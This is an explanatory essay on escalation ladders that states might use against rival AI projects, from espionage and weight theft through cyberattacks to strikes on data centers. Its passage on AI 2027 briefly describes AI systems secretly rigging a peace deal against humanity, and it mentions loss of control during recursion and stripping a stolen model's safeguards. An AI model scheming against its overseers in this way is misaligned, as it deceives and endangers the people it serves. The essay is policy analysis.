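# Escalation Ladders from Espionage to Physical Strikes on AI Infrastructure

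## What an escalation ladder is and what it would be aimed at

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile measures, called rungs, ordered from the mildest to the most severe. Planners use one to compare their options, and sometimes to let an opponent know what to expect. Some strategists expect that a state will try to stop a rival's AI project if it comes to see the project as a threat to its survival. The state could spy on the project, damage it in secret, attack it openly over computer networks, or bomb the data centers, the large buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models.

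### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's limits

The idea of an escalation ladder comes from Cold War nuclear strategy. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs for a confrontation between two nuclear-armed superpowers. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends in "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. Between them are six thresholds, which are boundaries that both sides recognize as marking a change in the kind of conflict. Kahn had earlier written about escalation as though nobody could control it. The British magazine Prospect links his change of mind to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages.

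Kahn called the ladder "a convenient list of the many options facing the strategist" and insisted that no crisis had to follow it to the top. In his view, either side in a typical limited conflict could win by trying harder, provided that the other did not match the effort. States stay on the lower rungs because they fear that the opponent will react, or overreact, and seldom because of the burden of the next step itself. Kahn described the result as a "competition in risk-taking".

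Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and conflict, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that limits in such a contest are more likely to hold when they are simple and distinctive. Enemies at war rarely negotiate limits in words. They show by their conduct what they will and will not do, which makes detailed rules hard to convey. "No gas" worked as a rule in the Second World War because it was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much, where and against whom. Rivers and national borders are useful limits because they are distinctive. Even an arbitrary line of latitude can serve, since such lines are "merely lines on a map, but they are on everybody's map". The line between nuclear and conventional weapons holds even where a small nuclear bomb would do no more damage than a large conventional raid, because everyone expects everyone else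 to treat the first nuclear explosion as a turning point. By Schelling's reasoning, two states in a conflict over AI could observe a rule such as "no missiles" far more easily than a rule allowing modest interference with a rival's computers. Kahn warned against breaking such rules for convenience, because states can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it.

### Kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. In this account, thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may place them differently. For example, during NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defense target purely because they suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb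 leaders saw their first use as a major escalation.

Vertical escalation is a move to more severe means, such as Germany's introduction of poison gas in the First World War. Horizontal escalation widens a conflict to new places or kinds of target. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration suggested it might answer an attack on Western Europe by attacking the Soviets or their allies elsewhere, for instance in Cuba. The distinction is loose. *Dangerous Thresholds* classes attacks on new categories of target as vertical escalation, and it treats starting computer-network attacks as something that could count as both.

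A second distinction concerns intent, and it matters more for policy. Escalation is deliberate when a state knows that it is crossing a threshold and hopes to gain by it. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War was deliberate, though it helped bring the United States into the war. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without expecting the other side to see the act as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces drove north into Korea, and China entered the war. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Chinese border had provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, much further south. (Escalation can also be plainly accidental, as when a pilot bombs the wrong target.)

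Deliberate and inadvertent escalation also need different remedies. Threats may deter a deliberate step, but they cannot dissuade a government from escalating when it does not know it is doing so. That government first needs to know where its opponent's thresholds are, which is the main argument for discussing a ladder before a crisis.

The RAND study nonetheless warns against taking the metaphor too seriously. Climbing a ladder is deliberate, whereas states can easily slide into escalation, so the study instead compares escalation to crossing the side of a treacherous ravine. A ladder also implies a fixed order that real measures may lack. It is unclear, for example, whether the first conventional bombardment of a city is worse than the first gas attack on soldiers. In a conflict over AI, one government might consider the theft of a model worse than a week without cooling at a data center,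 while its rival might think the opposite.

### The parts of an AI project

An AI project consists of machinery and information, and what an attack can achieve depends on which of the two it targets. The central step is the training run, in which many chips compute for weeks or months to produce a model. The result is a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

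Nobody can copy the machinery behind AI, and some of it is slow to replace. Much of the debate about attacking it starts from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that few companies can make chips good enough for the most advanced models, and that most of the world's AI computing sits in large data centers. A project that loses its chips must therefore buy from the same few producers as everyone else, or take chips from other work.

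The buildings are easier to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which adds several years. That implies roughly one or two years for an ordinary data center, including cooling. Electrical transformers, which change the voltage of grid power, can take years to replace, so a project might wait longer for power than for a new building. But companies with several sites can shift work between them, so they may lose much less time to an attack than the repairs take.

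Another kind of target is the chip supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, judge that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Chips already installed would keep running, but the blockage would hinder the project if it tried to expand or to recover from another attack.

Weights, training data and code are files, and their owners can keep as many copies as they like, so an attacker who wants to destroy them has to reach every copy. The same is true of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved partway through training. If a run fails, the project resumes from the last good checkpoint and loses only the work done since. Being easy to copy also makes files easy to steal, but theft leaves the owner's copy in place, so it helps the thief catch up without slowing the victim down.

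A state cannot copy an experienced researcher, and training a new one takes years. But the people who survive an attack on a data center still know how to build the next one, so physical damage only delays the project. The length of the delay depends on which part takes longest to replace. Once AI systems do much of the research, a project with one intact copy of the weights and enough chips can restore that part of its workforce almost at once. This would make chips a more valuable target and individual scientists a less valuable one.

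### What makes a project destabilizing

A destabilizing AI project is one that a rival state believes could give its owner decisive dominance or escape human control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has reason to fear both success and failure. If the project succeeds, its owner might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. They imagine AI that undermines the rival's nuclear deterrent by finding hidden missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by making a working missile shield possible. If the owner loses control of the system, every state is in danger, including allies. Governments have considered preventive attacks over lesser threats. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

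The definition depends on what the rival believes, and the rival may be wrong. The chips that train a dangerous model can also serve a consumer chatbot, and the two uses may look alike from outside. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes deterring a particular activity, intelligence recursion, which it defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development". Its example is one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Simple multiplication gives the labor of a million researchers. Real progress would be slower, since experiments still need chips and time, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year. A lead of a few months could then become one that no rival could close. According to the paper, a state that runs this process at full speed will probably lose control of it.

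Both dangers therefore arise from one activity, which makes it a better red line than a vague label such as "artificial general intelligence". Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion would turn a gap of months into a decisive one. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. These replies are in tension, because a faster recursion strengthens the case for stopping it but leaves less time to do so. The red line is useful only if recursion is fast enough to be decisive but slow enough for a rival to interrupt.

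### How near recursion is

AI companies have already automated part of their AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "led" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. About 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude.

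*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into a tree of categories, and had Claude study how staff carried them out. A separate Claude evaluator then rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, but none of the work reached full autonomy. Anthropic's own model produced these ratings, which is a reason to trust the direction of the trend more than the exact percentage.

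METR, an outside evaluation nonprofit, examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company in a newer assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had a high level of access to internal evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to read it.

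Those redactions matter for the red line. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, finds that public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A foreign government relying on such releases would know less than METR does. It would also face the problem that Schelling identified, because automation is measured as a percentage that climbs month by month, while "fully autonomous" sounds like an all-or-nothing distinction. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory has crossed the line when AI leads 95% of the work and a few engineers approve the results.

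### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed their ladder as part of a larger scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance and so has reason not to make one. They believe this condition largely exists already, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. They call any attack meant to disable a rival's project a "maiming attack", and the attacks they list run from covert interference to physical strikes. The name MAIM echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, but a state practicing MAIM would act before its rival's project succeeded, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that the threat may not deter at all,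 since a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still slow a determined rival, by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and would push it toward less dangerous methods. They see the standoff as temporary and as a source of pressure toward inspections and enforceable agreements. Until those exist, MAIM relies on each side interpreting the other's attacks correctly, so Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to spell out the rungs in advance.

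## The ladders that have been proposed

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a ladder with five rungs. The first is espionage, in which intelligence agencies learn what a rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which the attacker damages the project while hiding its involvement, for instance by spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues also put the theft of model weights on this rung. The third is open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, the fourth is physical strikes on the same targets, and the fifth is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI.

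Theft differs from sabotage in that the owner keeps a working copy, but a reader defending the paper gave a reason to group them. In a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, the reader argued that a state is threatened by the gap between its rival's AI and its own, and that stealing the weights narrows that gap.

Each rung differs from the one below it in a different way. Covert sabotage interferes with the rival's AI project, while espionage only observes it. An open cyberattack is no longer hidden, a physical strike uses explosives instead of code, and broader hostilities are aimed at targets other than the project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, points out that broader hostilities also involve another type of deterrence. Threats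 against the project deter by denial, because the rival should expect the project to fail, while threats against other assets deter by punishment, because the rival should expect to end up worse off even if the project succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided the threat is credible.

The line between cyberattacks and physical strikes best meets Schelling's standard of simple and distinctive limits, because everyone can tell whether a missile has landed. The line between covert and open attacks is weaker, because a victim can expose a covert operation weeks later by finding and publishing the evidence.

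Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a conflict to go far up their ladder. They write that some leaders might consider physical strikes if cyberattacks failed, but that such strikes are "likely unnecessary". Much of the case for the ladder depends on this claim about how well the lower rungs work.

### Other lists, and what each is for

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives a longer and more violent list. Delaney imagines China acting against the United States, though the same logic could apply to any pair of rivals. The list starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centers. Next comes physical sabotage that nobody can attribute, such as damage by hired criminals, followed by repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers. The fourth step is conventional missile strikes on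 data centers and the power grid, and the fifth is tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The last is nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States.

Delaney forecasts whether China would do enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney thinks the actions become much less likely as they become more severe. The list leaves out sanctions, export controls and proxy wars, which put pressure on a rival without attacking its AI.

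Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had proposed something much simpler in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He wanted an international ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a record of every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. The proposal has one rung, meant to enforce a treaty. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the airstrike could hit a country that never signed. That country would find it hard to tell enforcement from aggression. Still, the rule has a practical advantage over a ban on intelligence recursion, because a foreign government can see a large building full of chips more easily than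 it can judge how much of a laboratory's research is automated.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027, China, which has had spies inside OpenBrain for years, steals the weights of the company's best model. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing into a closely guarded zone cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. By August, the American government has tightened its limits on chip exports and asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. China also tries, without success, to open arms control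 talks. In October, OpenBrain researchers and executives who oppose a slowdown argue that strikes and a last-minute treaty both seem extreme and unlikely. In one of the story's two endings, the countries build up vast arsenals and make peace in 2029 under a deal that their AI systems have secretly rigged against humanity.

The table compares the four. Each number is a measure's place on its author's list, and a dash means the author lists no such step. The *AI 2027* column covers events up to October 2027.

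| Measure | Hendrycks and colleagues | Delaney | *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deterrent threat | Forecast | Treaty enforcement | Story |
| Espionage | 1 | – | A way to detect violations | China, for years |
| Theft of weights | 2 | – | – | China, February |
| Cyberattacks | 2 if covert, 3 if open | 1 | – | United States, February |
| Unattributed physical sabotage | 2, as covert sabotage | 2 | – | – |
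| Assassination of researchers | – | 3 | – | – |
| Conventional strikes on data centers | 4 | 4 | The only attack proposed | American planning, August |
| Nuclear attack | – | 5 (tactical), 6 (high-altitude) | – | – |
| Wider conflict | 5 | – | A risk worth running | Forces move around Taiwan, February |

The purposes overlap somewhat. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting sabotage or recommending it. Delaney later concluded that they were doing both. The difference matters because showing that a ladder would be dangerous gives critics an argument against adopting it, but states might follow it anyway.

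### The case for climbing slowly

A government can use a ladder for graduated response, starting with the mildest measure that might work and going further only if it fails. Abecassis of MIRI argues that this gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out which measures succeed, since it cannot know in advance.

A government can also use a ladder to communicate. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to clarify the rungs beforehand, as nuclear rivals once did, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a general war. Their TIME article for a wider audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, likewise calls on the United States to make its position on rival projects clear.

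Hendrycks and Khoja developed the argument in September 2025, in reply to critics who had said that deterrence cannot work without clear red lines. They grant that a threat triggered by something as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they deny that a red line must be precise. Courts apply words like "reasonable", and people still adjust their behavior to the law. Governments can begin with a rough line and refine it through talks. If talks fail, a state whose training run collapses under an early cyberattack learns that it has crossed a line, and there is still time to negotiate. Delaney makes a similar point about credibility. China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might dismiss another one, but it would find a series of increasingly severe attacks harder to dismiss.

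Hendrycks and Khoja expect the early rungs to expose a determined rival's intentions as well as slow it down. If the rival kept fortifying its data centers and refusing inspections after several rounds of mild attacks, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostility and could justify escalating further.

This last inference is weak. Any company would improve its security after a cyberattack, whether or not it planned to dominate the world. A government that treats stronger defenses as proof of hostile intent could provoke those defenses with a cyberattack and then escalate because of them. Refusing inspections is somewhat better evidence, though a state might also refuse because it does not want to reward an attack.

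### Whether both sides rank the rungs alike

A graduated response stays graduated only if the victim agrees about which measures are mild, and even the published ladders differ on this. Suppose hired criminals blow up part of a data center and nobody can prove who paid them. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder treats this as covert sabotage, which ranks below an open cyberattack. Delaney ranks it above every cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues sort attacks mainly by whether they are hidden, while Delaney gives more weight to physical destruction. A government could therefore escalate inadvertently if it chose a secret bombing as gentler than openly switching off a rival's cooling systems, and the rival considered the bombing far worse.

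A bigger problem is that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attack that a Chinese planner regards as the third rung of five could therefore look to Washington like grounds for nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, cite the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter. They say nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

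This is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it may make one rung of the ladder, cyberattacks on power plants, less usable. If American threats deter such attacks, China cannot count on using them against an American AI project. An attack confined to one data center might fall below Washington's limit, but the attacker could not be sure. The disagreement is a good argument for discussing the rungs in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But a ladder published by only one government would not show how its rival ranks the rungs.

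### Whether each side can see what the other is doing

The attacker has to know when to start. Wildeford and Delaney see no trigger in AI as unmistakable as a missile launch was in nuclear deterrence. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, and no single addition would seem worth a war. A developer might also move its work underground or spread it over many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder for states to observe than the MAIM proposal assumes.

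In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expect the uncertainty itself to cause conflict. They predict that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", a passage Mazarr later quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. Poor information would tempt frightened governments to attack too early whether or not anyone had written down a ladder.

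They are right about where the danger comes from, but a ladder could still make it worse. Governments demand less evidence for steps they consider small. A leader who would never bomb a data center based on one ambiguous intelligence report might well approve a quiet cyberattack, and the ladder gives that leader a reason to see it as a limited first move.

Abecassis also argues that the reasoning is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of a maiming attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat applies only once a rival has crossed the red line, and without inspections a state may be unable to tell that it has. Abecassis suggests that a state would have to threaten something easier to identify, such as assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. The state would then be starting at the top rung of the ladder. Espionage could provide the missing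 information instead, since Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and expect intelligence agencies to be spying on them anyway. This works only while security remains lax. In *AI 2027*, the United States catches the last Chinese spy inside OpenBrain in August, just as progress is becoming fastest.

The victim has to recognize which rung it is on. Delaney notes in a footnote to *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear at launch. American commanders might therefore mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one while the missiles were still in the air.

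### Whether there is time to climb

Even if a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the attacker would have little time to climb the ladder. Four rungs lie above espionage, so a six-month recursion would leave about six weeks for each. In that time the attacker has to carry out the operation and learn whether it worked, and the rival's leaders have to understand the message, debate it and reply.

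Delay also becomes riskier as the recursion proceeds. In *AI 2027*, nine months separate the first AI that outdoes the best human programmers from full superintelligence. By September, OpenBrain's AI systems are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so six weeks of waiting for an answer would cover six years of progress at the earlier pace. The figures are fictional, but in any accelerating process, waiting is least risky at the beginning, when the evidence is weakest.

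The RAND researchers add that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could probably prevent them from striking. A government that believes it is running out of time therefore has a reason to skip rungs. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes that if China learned the United States would reach superintelligence three months earlier, it might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as striking American data centers. He thinks the same moment could, at best, produce a deal.

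Mazarr doubts that there will be any such moment and expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with military benefits that take years to arrive. Governments would then have plenty of time to act but no obvious moment to do so. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic grew over several months, which doesn't neatly fit either picture because it is slower than a sudden leap but much faster than governments usually negotiate.

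Both camps would gain time by drawing the line earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which foreigners can monitor more easily. Abecassis acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's benefits. States would also be threatening projects that had not yet done anything dangerous, and a rival would be less likely to accept such a threat as self-defense.

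### Whether the mild rungs work

Abecassis watched two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects, but Abecassis had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. Abecassis concedes that this evidence is thin, because there were few games and their designers had to decide how much damage each attack would do. But it fits the fact that developers can already use checkpoints and spare sites to resume work after losing a training run or a building.

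Mazarr also doubts the upper rungs, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are much more fragile. The most advanced projects, they say, need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few enormous buildings, which give off too much heat to hide underground easily. They also think delaying a project would be worthwhile in itself.

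How much delay an attacker needs depends on how far behind it is. If China were two months behind, a cyberattack that delayed the United States by three months would erase the American lead. If China were two years behind, the same attack would hardly matter, and China would have to repeat it or escalate. Repeating an attack is difficult because the victim learns from each one what to protect. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to the theft of OpenBrain's model by sending military and intelligence staff to guard the next one.

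Some strategists prefer strengthening defenses to building an escalation ladder. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States disperse, conceal and fortify its own so that no first strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, favors resilience for similar reasons. Supporters of MAIM worry that some defenses could push rivals toward more severe attacks. Among the policies that would suit these supporters, Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that cyberattacks still work and rivals have less reason to use missiles. If a country secured its networks but left its data centers exposed to bombing, its rivals would be left with only the more severe rungs of the ladder.

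## Espionage as the first rung

A state that fears a rival's AI project first has to find out whether the fear is justified. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore start their ladder with espionage, in which the state reads a developer's internal messages, gets into its employees' devices and learns about its buildings. They think this is easy because an agency would need only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, to spy on most AI companies.

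### What spying is for

Spying helps a government decide whether to act. Leaders want to know how much research a rival's AI systems do without human help, how fast the work is moving and what the rival plans to do with the result. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, partly because Delaney expects China's understanding of AI to improve greatly. But spies can more easily report what a laboratory has built than predict what it will lead to. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so even accurate reports might not persuade them otherwise.

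Good intelligence can also prevent an attack. A spy may find that an alarming new data center mostly runs a consumer chatbot, or that a rumored breakthrough did not happen.

If a government decides to act, it needs to know what to attack. An attacker with old information might damage a building that the project no longer needs, and face the diplomatic consequences without gaining anything.

Spying may also remove the need to attack. Delaney suggests that if China could keep stealing American model weights deep into an intelligence recursion, the United States might never gain a large lead, so China would have no reason for sabotage.

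### Whether stealing a model is spying or sabotage

Stealing model weights is a borderline case. Hendrycks and colleagues place it just above their "covert sabotage threshold", alongside attacks that make chips fail more often, even though the theft doesn't disable anything.

The argument for counting the theft as espionage is that governments have long treated copying secrets this way, even secrets about decisive weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. Britain imprisoned Fuchs, but neither Britain nor the United States treated the theft as an attack.

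Stealing model weights arguably belongs on a higher rung because weights are the finished product. Even with stolen bomb designs, Soviet engineers still had to make plutonium and build a bomb, whereas a state with enough suitable chips could start using a stolen model quickly. It could also remove the model's safeguards, or study its copy for weaknesses to exploit in the owner's systems. The owner can never be sure of getting every copy back.

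The more chips a thief has, the more of the owner's lead the theft cancels. Delaney points out that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models. A thief with a tenth of the owner's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model to do research, so in a recursion it would immediately start falling behind again. The stolen model would also become outdated quickly. If the recursion speeds up research tenfold, weights stolen six weeks ago are missing about 60 weeks of progress at the old pace. A state with plenty of chips might catch up with a single theft, but one with few would have to steal repeatedly and risk discovery each time.

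A ladder that gives the theft of model weights one fixed place leaves out how many chips the thief has, which matters most to the victim. The theft is close to ordinary spying if the thief has few chips, but it belongs on a higher rung if the thief has many, because the victim could then lose an advantage it was counting on for its security.

### How spying comes to look like an attack

Even a state that only wants information can set off a conflict. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains how, building on an older idea in international relations called the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe, and their reactions leave the first state less safe too.

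Suppose Chinese intelligence wants to know whether an American laboratory has begun a recursion. Breaking into a well-guarded network can take months, so the agency gets in before a crisis and keeps a hidden way back. At this point it only wants to watch, but access that lets an intruder read files often also lets them alter or delete those files, or can be extended to do so with a little more work.

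When the laboratory finds the intruder, its staff can see some of what the intruder has done, but not what Beijing will order next month. If they assume the intruder is only spying and are wrong, they could lose a training run, so they have reason to assume the worst. The American government may then break into Chinese networks to learn what the intruder was planning. Chinese defenders who discover that operation cannot be sure it is only spying either, so they also have reason to assume the worst.

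The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defense is easier than attack, or when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, is clearly defensive because it cannot be used to invade. Buchanan thinks neither condition does much to ease the dilemma for computer networks, where a defensive intrusion can look just like preparation for an attack.

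Chinese officials already have a defensive motive to spy on American AI companies. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, but an official who considers these models a risk would want to know what the companies will build next.

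An intruder's location gives defenders some evidence of intent. Someone reading a laboratory's office messages is probably spying, while someone hiding in the control systems of a nearby power plant is probably preparing an attack. Intent is hardest to judge when the intruder is in the machines that train the model, because a thief and a saboteur would both want to be there. This is another reason to rank weight theft above ordinary espionage, because the thief has to enter the systems where an intruder is most alarming.

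### Volt Typhoon

American agencies had to make this kind of judgment about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese government, which denies involvement. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's first break-ins at infrastructure organizations on Guam and the American mainland to mid-2021. In May 2023, Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

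By February 2024, American agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves for disruption. Their joint advisory with allied governments, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (ASD's ACSC), explained that the group's targets and behavior did not fit ordinary spying. The victims included water and energy companies, which hold few secrets worth years of effort. Bamber and Shelley nevertheless describe the operation as both a long espionage campaign and apparent preparation for a conflict over Taiwan.

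Reaching that judgment took more than two years and evidence from many victims. An AI company that finds one intruder in its own network would have much less evidence.

The group is still active. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that after the FBI disrupted one of the group's networks of hijacked devices in early 2024, it relied more heavily on another. In findings published in October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen saw the group replace a whole chain of devices in under two minutes. They have notified hundreds of victims, including energy and water organizations, and warn that they have not seen everything. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities.

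These findings are hard to reconcile with an earlier claim by the National Security Agency, reported in HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. The findings show that Volt Typhoon keeps finding ways in, but they don't show that it could shut down a power plant on command.

A state that wants the option of an open cyberattack on an AI data center's power supply has to obtain access long before it attacks. It would therefore be preparing for the third rung of the MAIM ladder while it appeared to be on the first.

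### How governments usually answer spies

Governments seldom use force against a state that spies on them. In 1971, Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred 15 more from returning, and Moscow responded with fewer expulsions. In 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. In 2015, American officials blamed China for stealing the personal records of more than 21 million people from a government personnel office. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, publicly expressed some admiration for the operation and suggested that the United States would have done the same if it could.

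As his remark suggests, states tolerate espionage mainly because nearly every capable government spies and none wants a rule that it would have to obey itself. No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage. Governments can punish individual spies under domestic law without treating the sponsoring state as an attacker, and they need not respond publicly if they keep the discovery secret. Some spying also makes rivals safer. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means that each used to check the other's compliance.

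The United States has tried to treat commercial theft differently from other espionage. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. This distinction is hard to apply to AI companies. Their models are commercial products, but a rival government may see them as a threat to its survival and believe it has every right to spy on them.

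The United States has publicly answered recent hacking with disruption and stronger defenses rather than military force, even after concluding that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage. In August 2026, it disrupted hacking platforms run by QTFY, another group it links to the Chinese state (Kovacs, *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, 2026). The main American cybersecurity agency has also started a program to help utilities keep operating while under attack (The Washington Times, 2026).

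AI companies are quietly taking their own countermeasures. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that by mid-November Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024.

### Known cases against AI developers

The clearest recent case is a theft that has not been proved to be state espionage. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied thousands of pages about the chips and software the company uses to train large AI models. He did this while pursuing business in China, where he later founded an AI company. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

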